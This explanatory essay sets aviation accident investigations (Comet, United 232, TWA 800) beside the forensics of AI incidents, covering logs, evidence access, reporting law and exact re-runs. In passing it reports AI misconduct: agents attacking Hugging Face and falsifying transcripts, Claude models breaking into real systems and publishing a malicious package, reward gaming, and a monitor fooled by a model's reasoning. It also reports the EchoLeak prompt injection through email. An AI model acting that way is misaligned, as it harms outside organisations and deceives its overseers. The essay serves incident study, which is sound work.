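The tank test showed that a Comet's cabin could fail from fatigue early in its life, but it did not show that the Elba aircraft's cabin had done so. At the inquiry, Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, argued that if a typical cabin lasted 3,000 flights, two others were unlikely to both fail after about 1,000. The RAE replied that the lives of cabins built to the same drawings can differ by a factor of at least nine when the stress is high. The lives of the three Comet cabins differed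 by a factor of little more than three.

This reply only partly answers Tye, because one test can't show whether G-ALYU's cabin was typical or unusually durable. The tank test also left out vibration and the loads of take-off and landing, and the RAE thought 3,060 flights in the tank might equal 2,500 in service. Tye could suggest no other cause. He accepted that fatigue would become the most probable explanation if investigators confidently ruled out every alternative, but they needed the wreckage to do that.

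### Reconstructing the Elba aircraft

The wreckage lay 130 to 180 m down. The Navy found it with underwater television, which nobody had used for this purpose before, and lifted it with a large grab. By the end of August it had recovered about 70% of the aircraft by weight, and the RAE mounted the pieces on frames in their original positions.

Investigators first worked out how the Comet had come down. Crushing from the impact with the water showed which way each large piece was facing when it struck. Only the centre of the wing had burned. So the aircraft had fallen in a few big pieces, one of them on fire, as a farmer on Elba had seen. The RAE checked this with wooden models designed to break apart at the suspected places. It released them from a balloon and photographed their fall, and the pieces came down as the wreckage suggested.

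To find out which part had broken first, the investigators looked for marks that one part had left on another. The wings had smears of blue paint and deep scratches from pieces of the cabin wall. Some of these marks continued across the line where the wing had snapped, so they must have been made before the break, when the cabin had burst but the wings were still attached. Withey describes similar evidence that coins and carpet from the cabin had struck the tail. The Italian pathologists reported injuries from sudden decompression, and burns that came after death, which fits a fire that started after the burst.

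One engine was missing its turbine disc, the heavy spinning wheel at the back, which can cut through an aircraft if it breaks loose. But de Havilland's engine company found that the other three engines were about to fail at the same place. Four engines are unlikely to develop the same fault at once, so the engineers looked for something that had happened to all of them. A spinning disc resists tilting, as a gyroscope does, so if the wing had suddenly pitched nose down, the discs would have bent their shafts sideways. The company tested this by hanging up a running engine and letting it swing like a pendulum. When the engine turned at about 180 degrees a second, its disc broke off in the same way. The missing disc was therefore a result of the break-up, not its cause.

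The tank test also showed the investigators where to search. If the cabin had burst, panels would have blown clear and landed some way behind the rest of the wreckage. In July the search moved back along the flight path towards Rome, into water so deep that trawling was the only practical method. In August the RAE received a piece of the cabin roof that an Italian fishing boat had caught. It contained two small windows covering the aerials of the automatic direction finder (ADF), a radio navigation aid. The examiners followed the directions of tearing back to the rear ADF window and found fatigue beside a bolt hole near one of its corners.

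Bruno Jablonsky, an engineer who made wooden propellers, offered the only rival theory. De Havilland had glued the cabin's stiffeners to its skin. Jablonsky saw parted glue in the wreckage and thought repeated heating and cooling had weakened it. The court replied that the rear of the cabin had hit the sea open end first, which tore apart every kind of joint there, so parted glue was not evidence of a failure in flight. The glue in G-ALYU was still sound after 3,521 hours of the same heating and cooling.

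### Where the Comet's crack began

The court thought the crack had probably started at that bolt hole. The only other possible origin was the opposite corner of the same window, where workers had accidentally made a crack about 5 mm long in a reinforcing plate. They had drilled a small hole at each end of the crack to stop it growing, which was normal practice. No witness could find any fatigue there, so the evidence for the bolt hole is stronger.

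The break in the Comet's cabin began at an aerial window in the roof, although popular accounts blame square windows for the crash. The passenger windows had rounded corners with a radius of 3 inches. The window openings raised the stress around them, but later work has focused more on the holes beside them. In *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (1962), Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris put another Comet cabin through more than 11,000 pressure cycles. Cracks appeared at 16 corners, and every one started at a rivet hole, even though the stress in that area, before counting the effect of the hole itself, was only about half the stress at the edge of the opening. They explained that a sharp-edged hole might triple the stress around it, which would make it about one and a half times the stress at the edge.

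None of those cracks was at an ADF window, and the first did not appear until 5,248 cycles. The test applied no wing loads, which partly explains the longer life. But the Elba aircraft failed at 1,290 flights in a place where the later cabin had no cracks after nearly nine times as many cycles. This suggests the bolt hole was unusual.

Wanhill and colleagues, drawing on the engineer Swift's 1987 work, point out two weaknesses there. Workers had cut a conical recess so that the bolt's head would lie flush, which left a knife edge in the skin. A notch in the nearby frame, made to let a stiffener through, concentrated the stress at the first bolt. Swift also explained why the crack was so destructive. The cabin could have survived a long crack midway between the notches, but stopping a crack along the line of the notches required extra straps, which the Comet didn't have.

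Withey has looked for the flaw itself. In *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I* (1997) he estimated it at about 0.1 mm. In 2019 he presented scanning electron microscope images of a replica of the fracture, in which the initial defect extended about 1.5 mm from the bolt hole. He attributed it to manufacturing. From the growth of cracks in the tank tests, he derived a rule for how far a crack of length a (in metres) grows in one flight under a stress S (in pascals):

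da/dN = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴¹ × S⁵ × (πa)^(5/2)

Adding up the flights from a starting length a₀ to a final length a₁ gives

N = (2/3) × (a₀^(−3/2) − a₁^(−3/2)) ÷ (1.5 × 10⁻⁴¹ × S⁵ × π^(5/2))

At a stress of 128 MPa, a crack would take a calculated 1,272 flights to grow from 1.5 mm to 165 mm, compared with the 1,290 flights the aircraft had made.

The method is far too imprecise to justify an error of only 18 flights. The result depends on the fifth power of the stress, so reducing the stress by a tenth raises the predicted life to about 2,150 flights. Withey notes that the RAE measured a general skin stress of only 69 MPa, which would give about 28,000 flights. If the flaw was 0.1 mm long, as he had estimated in 1997, the prediction is about 74,000. The calculation shows that a 1.5 mm flaw could explain the early failure, but it can't confirm that the flaw was that size.

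According to the formula, a crack that starts at 1.5 mm stays shorter than 2.4 mm for half its life and shorter than 7 mm for 90% of it, at any stress. Atkinson and colleagues likewise found that a crack of about 6 mm was around 90% of the way through its life, but this is not independent confirmation, because Withey took his growth rates partly from their test. An inspector would have had very little chance of finding the crack on the Elba aircraft, because it was short for most of its life and hidden under a reinforcing plate.

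Investigators therefore know the sequence and the mechanism of the Elba accident from separate lines of evidence, and they have a probable location for the first crack. As with the crank, they could attribute the accident to the flaw or to the high stress around it. A. J. Murphy, a professor of metallurgy, told the court that with stress so high he saw no need to pursue "the last final speck" that had started the crack. De Havilland planned a thicker skin and redesigned windows, so that small flaws would no longer matter. The court said only that the cause of the Naples accident was at least possibly the same.

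### The fan disk of United 232

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke up during cruise. Its first-stage fan disk, which holds the large blades at the front of the engine, had failed. The flying pieces led to the loss of all three hydraulic systems, which powered the flight controls (NTSB, 1990). The crew could barely steer, and the aircraft crashed during an attempted landing at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died.

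A spinning disk pulls outwards on itself, and the stress is highest around its central hole, called the bore. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation A-90-88 through -91* (1990) traces the start of the break to a patch of "hard alpha" on the surface of the bore, near its forward corner. Hard alpha is a brittle spot that can form in titanium while the metal is being made. Such a flaw can act as a small crack from the start, so fatigue can break the disk much sooner than if the metal were sound.

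Investigators could date the crack from its striations because each flight put the disk through one large load cycle. The disk had made 15,503 flights, and the NTSB (1990) found that the number of major striations was nearly the same and concluded that the crack had started very early in the disk's life. By the time of the accident, the crack was long enough for the disk to break under an ordinary load.

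The most important question was whether inspectors could have found the crack, and a rough striation count was enough to answer it. Maintenance staff had inspected the disk six times, most recently 760 flights before the accident. The count would have to be about 20 times too high for the crack to have started after that inspection, so there is no real doubt that the crack was already there.

The last inspection had followed the airline's procedures, so the NTSB examined the procedures. Its report, *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, gives the probable cause as "inadequate consideration given to human factors limitations" in the airline's inspection and quality control. In other words, the system relied on people to notice small cracks without allowing enough for how easily people miss them. The probable cause statement also mentions the flaw in the titanium, but as the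 place where the undetected crack began.

In this case, physical evidence traced the failure back to a flaw formed when the metal was made. Yet the board's statement of cause begins with an event near the end of the disk's life. The flaw and the later event were both contributing factors by ICAO's test, but the board's emphasis makes sense for prevention because nobody can remove a flaw from a disk already in service, while an airline can find the crack and retire the disk.

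### The fuel tank of TWA 800

TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, left New York for Paris on the evening of 17 July 1996. It was climbing through about 13,760 feet when an explosion occurred and the aircraft broke up (Flight Safety Foundation, 2001). All 230 people on board died. The aircraft dated from 1971 and had made 16,869 flights, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-100*, so fatigue, which had caused the Comet crashes and several later accidents, was an obvious possible cause.

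The NTSB's *TWA 800 Overview* lists three possible causes: a structural failure that let the cabin pressure out, a bomb or missile, and an explosion of fuel vapour in the centre wing tank, which lies between the wings. The first evidence of a break-up in the air came from radar. After the aircraft's transponder stopped replying, the radar still received echoes from solid objects that were spreading apart. The wreckage was also spread out, and the board marked the areas where it lay as red, yellow and green zones. Pieces that leave an aircraft first usually land first along its path, although light pieces drift and heavy ones carry on further. The RAE used the same reasoning in 1954 when it sent trawlers back towards Rome.

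According to a first-hand account copied onto MDWiki's *Talk:TWA Flight 800/stuff*, Navy divers and then fishing trawlers recovered more than 95% of the aircraft. More than 30 people spent many months sorting the pieces and rebuilding a 93-foot length of the fuselage, including the tank. A reconstruction this large lets investigators follow damage from one piece to the next and see where there is none. The board found no fatigue, corrosion or structural fault that could have started the break-up.

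A bomb or missile was the most serious rival explanation, partly because witnesses had seen fireballs. A high explosive drives hot gas and fragments into nearby metal fast enough to leave small pits, whereas burning vapour pushes on the walls of a tank more slowly. The board found no such pits. Some doubt remains because 5% of the wreckage is missing, and the pieces closest to a blast might be the smallest and hardest to recover. But an explosion strong enough to break up a 747 should have marked many pieces, and it seems unlikely that all of them stayed on the seabed.

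In its final report, the NTSB (2000) concluded that the fireballs were burning, falling wreckage, so the witnesses had seen the later part of the break-up and not its cause. The NTSB also considered it very unlikely that lightning, a meteor or a missile fragment had ignited the tank.

The NTSB could not determine with certainty what ignited the vapour. Its press release named the most likely source as a short circuit outside the tank that allowed too much voltage into the fuel gauge wiring. Investigators could not establish where in the tank the vapour ignited or how the electrical energy escaped from the wiring. A spark can ignite vapour without leaving a lasting mark, and the explosion, the fire and the fall into the sea could have destroyed any mark it did leave.

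The board reached its best guess by comparing possible sources and eliminating the less likely ones, much as Tye had recommended for the Comet. But the Comet investigation also had physical evidence of the origin, because the roof panel showed fatigue where the tearing began. No comparable piece of metal supports the fuel gauge theory. For TWA 800, the sequence and mechanism are well established, but the board could only judge which origin was most likely.

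The board still recommended changes. A fuel tank explosion needs both flammable vapour and a source of ignition, and the NTSB's *In-flight Breakup Over The Atlantic Ocean* (2000) addresses both. A tank that contains no flammable vapour cannot explode in this way, even if the aircraft's wiring is faulty. By contrast, the Comet committee knew neither the mechanism nor the origin of the failure in early 1954, and its long list of modifications did not strengthen the cabin.

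## What evidence survives an AI incident, and who holds it?

The break-up of TWA Flight 800 may have destroyed any trace of what ignited its fuel. An AI incident rarely damages the model in this way. The weights are a file on the developer's computers, and an agent that deletes a customer's home folder doesn't change that file. When evidence is unavailable, it is often because nobody stored it, or because the company that did has since deleted it or won't show it to outsiders.

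### What an investigator would want

Ezell and colleagues sort the useful information into three categories. Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it. System documentation and access includes records of how the developer trained and changed the model, and a way to run the same version again. Tool information covers the browsers, code libraries and accounts the agent used, including their state before and after use.

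In the table below, the system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. A random seed is the number from which a computer generates a series of random choices. Serving software runs the model and passes text to and from it. Checkpoints are copies of the model's weights from partway through training. Practice differs between companies, so the entries describe what is usual.

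| Evidence | Does anyone normally keep it? | If it is lost, can anyone recreate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | The developer keeps the weights; a customer may know only a version name | No |
| System prompt | Yes, if the logs store the model's full input | No, unless a copy exists elsewhere |
| Transcript | Yes, but often for a limited time | No, because a new run may go differently |
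| Hidden chain of thought | The developer may keep it; users often never see it | No |
| Tool outputs | Yes, if the transcript includes them | Sometimes, if the outside system hasn't changed |
| Activations | Rarely | Yes, from the weights and the exact input |
| Random seeds | Varies | No, but the transcript shows the resulting choices |
| Serving software | Usually the code, less often the exact set-up on the day | Partly |
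| Training checkpoints | Some of them | Only by repeating the training, perhaps with a different result |
| Training data | Usually, by the developer | Partly, if the original sources still exist |
| State of outside systems | Rarely | No |

The weights are among the best-preserved evidence, but few people can examine them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call this an inversion. The longest-lasting evidence, such as weights and training data, usually stays with the developer, while the evidence closest to the event may vanish within seconds unless someone had arranged to record it. They rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear and advise investigators to collect the shortest-lived first.

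Developers keep some checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) for their own purposes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company undid three days of a model's training after the model began to game its rewards, then resumed from an earlier checkpoint. An investigator could test a series of checkpoints to see when a tendency appeared.

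When logs are missing, investigators may be unable to determine even how a failure happened. EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed hidden instructions in an email to make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could learn this from public notices, but they couldn't tell whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or recognised it as malicious and obeyed it anyway.

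### Why activations can be recomputed

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank processor memory, which holds the model's activations while it runs, first among short-lived evidence. They consider its recovery "largely aspirational". If an investigator has the weights, losing this memory matters much less than it seems, because running the model again can produce the same activations.

Call the weights W and the tokens in the model's input x₁, x₂ and so on. The activations at one layer of the network, when the model has read as far as token t, are

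activations = f(W, x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

where f is the model's fixed calculation. Chance affects only the choice of each next token, and the transcript already records those choices. So an investigator can feed the stored text back through the same weights and read off the activations, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The random seed isn't needed.

Developers rarely store activations because they take up far more space than text. A hypothetical model with 100 layers that produces 10,000 numbers per layer for each token would generate a million numbers per token, or 2 megabytes at two bytes each. The activations from a run of a million tokens would fill 2 terabytes, while the text would take up about 4 megabytes.

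The method only works with the exact input. If an agent has replaced its conversation history with a summary, as the one that deleted the Meta safety director's emails apparently did, an investigator who feeds in the full conversation will calculate activations that never occurred. The logs therefore have to record the model's input at each step.

A fracture surface, by contrast, cannot be calculated from records. Even with the Comet's drawings and complete flight history, an engineer could not have calculated the pattern of ridges on its fracture.

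### Logs and flight recorders

An airliner carries recorders built to survive a crash, which store cockpit sound and measurements such as speed and the positions of the controls. A good transcript serves a similar purpose for an AI agent and is in some ways more complete, since it contains the exact text the model received and wrote. The model's chain of thought is more like the cockpit sound, which records what the pilots said to each other but not everything they were thinking.

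Both kinds of record are kept for a limited time. Many cockpit voice recorders keep only the last two hours and record over anything older. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. Two hours is usually enough for a crash, because people know about it at once, but a data leak can go unnoticed for much longer than 30 days.

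Aviation rules specify what a flight recorder must store, but AI developers largely decide for themselves what to record. An agent may also be able to tamper with its own record. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Investigators should therefore compare transcripts with records the agent couldn't reach, such as network logs.

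### What each level of access allows

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. A white-box investigator has the model's weights and the data and software that produced it. A grey-box investigator has the records of the model's use, including prompts, logs and tool outputs, but not the model itself. A black-box investigator has only the model's inputs and outputs.

They illustrate this with an invented financial firm that uses another company's model as an adviser. Over several weeks the adviser steers clients towards a fraudulent product, then makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider can compare the weights with an earlier version and look for corrupted examples in the training data. The firm can reconstruct the adviser's actions and test whether a document the adviser had looked up caused the behaviour, but finds that the document alone doesn't reproduce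 it. A regulator sees only the harmful advice and whatever the companies hand over. By the time it investigates, the provider has updated the model.

In the example, the provider has high confidence in its answer, the firm medium and the regulator low. The provider's confidence seems too high, because Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models and should count as indicators, not proof. White-box access lets an investigator test more things, but it doesn't make the tests reliable.

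Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a more practical solution to the regulator's difficulty, called model-version attestation. It is a verifiable, dated record that links an output to the model version and settings that produced it. Providers can already calculate a hash of the weights file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash can show that the file hasn't changed since the incident, but not that it produced the harmful advice.

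*FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) sorts the gaps by question instead of by access. It matches the traces an AI system leaves with the questions an investigator might ask, and judges whether existing methods can answer them. In terms of the crank, these methods can recover the sequence but mostly not the origin. They can show what an agent did, where its training data came from and whether somebody swapped the model during installation. Investigators need new techniques to link an action to the input that prompted it, to determine how a given piece of training changed the model, and to explain how the model reaches its conclusions.

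Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to start with ordinary documents, test results and version histories, and often to leave the model until last. They tried their catalogue on the NTSB's public file on a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Of the 30 AI-related items in the file, 26 concerned matters such as policies, procedures, documentation and audits. The other four were sensor data or the system's outputs, and none was the trained model or its training data. The case shows that a safety board can learn a lot without a model's weights, though one well-documented crash can't show how useful the weights would be in other cases.

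### Finding an incident in the records

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have had internet access. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents in which models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package.

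The earliest of the three dated from April. Anthropic had the transcripts all along, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Before July, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. The three incidents comprised six runs, about one in 23,500. If a reviewer had checked a random 1% of the runs, the chance of including even one of the six would have been

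1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%

The full review also missed an incident. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set from runs with internet access that its first search, which relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, had overlooked. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, so the evidence had been in the company's files for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including other kinds of tests and training runs. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (just under 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe.

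This makes another large incident in those files less likely, but four known cases are too few to test the search well. A method that misses three incidents in ten would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The reviewing model can also be misled. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

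People outside the company may notice incidents that its software doesn't detect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis which found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

Inspectors can miss physical evidence too, as they did with United 232's fan disk. But they knew which disk to examine, and UPS had only 26 MD-11s to check for broken bearing races. A developer has to search millions of transcripts for a kind of failure it may not have thought of.

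### Who controls the evidence

After an air accident, the NTSB can take possession of the wreckage and decide who examines it. The manufacturer and the airline usually send experts to help, but they can't keep the broken part or veto the report. The board has less control over paperwork, such as the early bearing analysis that Boeing no longer has.

The outside investigators of the 2026 AI incidents worked on terms they had agreed with the developers. For the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose which dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information. It supplied about 1,300 transcripts with their raw chains of thought, but allowed the investigators to quote only 30 passages of that reasoning. A small fraction of the agents' activity was missing from the data. The visit was planned for two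 days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave them a broader set of transcripts when they pointed out gaps.

METR accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. But it acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and said this had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. The NTSB doesn't face this pressure because it doesn't need a manufacturer's invitation to investigate a crash.

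Anthropic's agreement with METR on the four Claude incidents is broader. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. In July, Anthropic also spoke of letting METR run the relevant models. This covers most of what METR wants for such work. According to The Decoder, that includes running the models, reading complete transcripts or environments, and interviewing staff.

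In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its own employees, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. An earlier METR project, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was much more restricted. Its reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

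Reviewers can get better access without the public seeing the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about the pace of research and not the break-ins, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose this, so readers know they can't check much of the basis for its conclusions.

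### Legal duties to record and report

The EU's AI Act places its main logging duties on "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in areas such as hiring and credit. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lives, in enough detail to reconstruct how they functioned. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both must generally keep them for at least six months, so a company could have deleted the transcript of a January incident by August.

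Article 26 also makes a deployer that identifies a serious incident inform the provider and the authorities. Under Article 73, the provider must report it, within deadlines that Sidhu and colleagues summarise as follows:

| Serious incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The Act's obligations take effect in stages, so they don't all bind every system at the same time. Its definition of a serious incident requires that harm has occurred, which excludes near misses.

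California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model if either causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

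The four Claude break-ins would probably not have qualified under the definition in California's SB 53, because Anthropic reported no injuries, no stolen weights and no attempt by the models to conceal their actions. If so, the law left Anthropic to decide whether to disclose them.

### Reasons to keep less or share less

Agents' logs can contain private emails, medical questions, passwords and a company's unpublished code, so storing complete transcripts puts the people in them at risk. Removing names may not be enough to protect them. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a default period, extended if an incident needs investigation and longer from the start for riskier tasks such as handling money. This is a sensible compromise for incidents that people notice quickly, but it doesn't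 help with one that nobody suspects until the default period has passed.

Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold evidence from the public than from a small group of investigators. Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts of its July incidents from the public to protect the affected organisations, but planned to let METR read all of them. Similarly, NTSB investigators listen to the cockpit recording after an aviation accident, but US law bars the board from releasing the audio, so the public gets a written transcript.

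Commercial secrecy is harder to judge from outside. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research protected information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That could be a safety concern, since faster competitors might take less care, but a company would also give this reason to protect an ordinary trade secret. Only someone who has seen the redacted material can tell which explanation applies.

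Developers have a good reason not to send every investigator a copy of the weights, because anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic cut the number of staff and automated software accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. But investigators can study a model without taking a copy. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up secure access on their own premises, or remote connections that let approved investigators examine the model's internal workings.

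## Can an AI failure be run again exactly?

An investigator can't repeat the fracture of a crank, but one with access to a model's weights can give the same model the same task again. The result may differ, although in principle a computer using the same weights can repeat the calculation exactly. A company's servers often produce different text from the same input, and the websites, files and people the agent dealt with may have changed.

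### Why a re-run should match

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum covers all possible tokens. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance and their scores are one point apart. At a temperature of 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 73% and the other 27%. At 0.5 they have 88% and 12%. As T approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 100%, so at "temperature zero" the software simply takes the highest-scoring token.

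At any other temperature, the software uses random numbers, which it generates from the random seed. If the first token covers the range from 0 to 0.73 and the second covers the rest up to 1, a random number of 0.80 selects the second token. Starting again from the same seed produces 0.80 again, and therefore the same token.

Even when a model's output involves randomness, a failure will repeat token for token if the weights, input, seed and arithmetic are all the same. The arithmetic is the hardest of these to control.

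### How other people's requests affect the arithmetic

Computers round the result of an addition when it has too many digits to store, so the order of the additions matters. In the 64-bit number format that most programming languages use,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Language models often store numbers in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a more extreme example, in which adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

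The order of additions can change between two runs of the same model, and Thinking Machines Lab traced this variation to batching. A server handles several customers' requests together, and its software divides up long sums differently depending on how many requests there are. A busy server can therefore round differently from a quiet one, even though no text passes between the customers. A common explanation is instead that a graphics processor (GPU) does many additions at once, and their order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. But when the lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

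Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 versions, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so the model's scores for the two continuations were probably almost equal, and a rounding difference could reverse their order.

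The company then rewrote the operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed the model. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

### Repeatable arithmetic in 2026

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, now have repeatable modes of their own. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested them against a strict standard: with the same model, set-up, prompt and random state, every score must match to the last bit. They varied the batch size, but also whether the server read a prompt in one piece or several and whether it reused stored work from an earlier request. On one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations they tried passed every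 test. On another, Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons of every kind.

In one of these tests, Qin and colleagues had the model generate a response token by token, then fed the same text back in and compared the scores. An investigator recovers activations from a transcript in much the same way. With vLLM's ordinary settings, only 53 of 384 comparisons on Llama matched exactly. A difference in the final digit alone counts as a mismatch, so the mismatches may not matter to someone who wants to read the activations. In a replay, though, a tiny difference can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied.

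The serving program Vosti comes with a mathematical proof of repeatability, and its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It runs on a single GPU, whereas large commercial models need many, and it doesn't guarantee the same bits on different hardware. It is also slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

Companies don't use repeatable arithmetic all the time, mainly because it is slower. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that in one case, a single request that needed repeatable arithmetic forced a whole batch through the slower operations and cut the server's output by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why repeatable modes are largely confined to debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) proposes a faster method, which pads batches to a constant shape so that most of the fast operations can stay unchanged.

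An investigator can accept a slower model, but a repeatable mode helps with an exact replay only if it was already on during the incident. If it is switched on afterwards, the re-runs will match one another but may not match the incident. The investigator would then have to recreate the original batches, which requires a record of how the server combined other customers' requests.

### How small differences grow

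Once one token differs, the model's next calculation has a different input, so later tokens may differ too. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and each matches the original with a probability of 0.999, provided all the earlier ones did. The probability that the whole run matches is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If each step has a one in a thousand chance of a mismatch, the probability that a run of 5,000 steps matches in full is less than 1%. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, uses the same reasoning to argue that the number of random choices matters far more than how predictable each one is. That seems overstated. Cutting a run from 1,000 steps to 100 raises the probability of a full match to about 90%, but so does keeping all 1,000 steps and reducing the chance of a mismatch at each to one in ten thousand.

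Some steps are more likely than others to change when a model is rerun. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities varied between runs on several kinds of GPU. The variation was significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. This is because, at a temperature of 1, if rounding changes the gap between two tokens' scores by a small amount d, a probability p changes by about p(1 − p)d. The change is 0.25d when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01d when p is 0.99. Runs therefore tend to diverge where two continuations were about equally likely.

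For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of agents fixing software bugs. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a class called Paginator. One run then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file and the second a whole directory. The first put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded.

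For one of the models tested, two runs at its recommended temperature typically diverged at the fifth token. At temperature zero they still diverged, typically at the 56th token.

### Three kinds of re-run

People use "re-run" for three procedures. The first is bit-exact replay, an attempt to repeat the original run in every detail. The second is resampling, in which investigators restart the model from a chosen point in a stored transcript, often after editing it, to see how often the model acts the same way. The third is simulated replication, in which they build a new test environment that resembles the incident and run the model from the start.

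| Kind of re-run | What stays the same | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-exact replay | Weights, input, seed, arithmetic and tool outputs | Nothing, if it works |
| Resampling | Weights, and the transcript up to the chosen point apart from any edit | Everything the model writes and does afterwards |
| Simulated replication | Weights and the general situation | The whole run and many details of the surroundings |

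A replay doesn't need the outside world. When the model requests a web page, the software can supply the copy from the transcript, and when the model deletes a folder, no real folder has to be deleted. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that works this way. The tool reports how often the model's actions match the originals, because models on companies' servers don't reliably produce the same output twice. A model on a private machine, handling one request at a time with a fixed seed, did replay exactly.

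A resampled model may soon issue a command that it never issued in the original run. No stored answer exists for that command, so investigators need working tools. They can restore the agent's own computer from a backup, if one exists, but a live website may have changed since the incident. People who answered the agent's emails may answer differently, especially if they now know what happened. Some actions are also too harmful to repeat, such as Claude Mythos 5's publication of a malicious software package.

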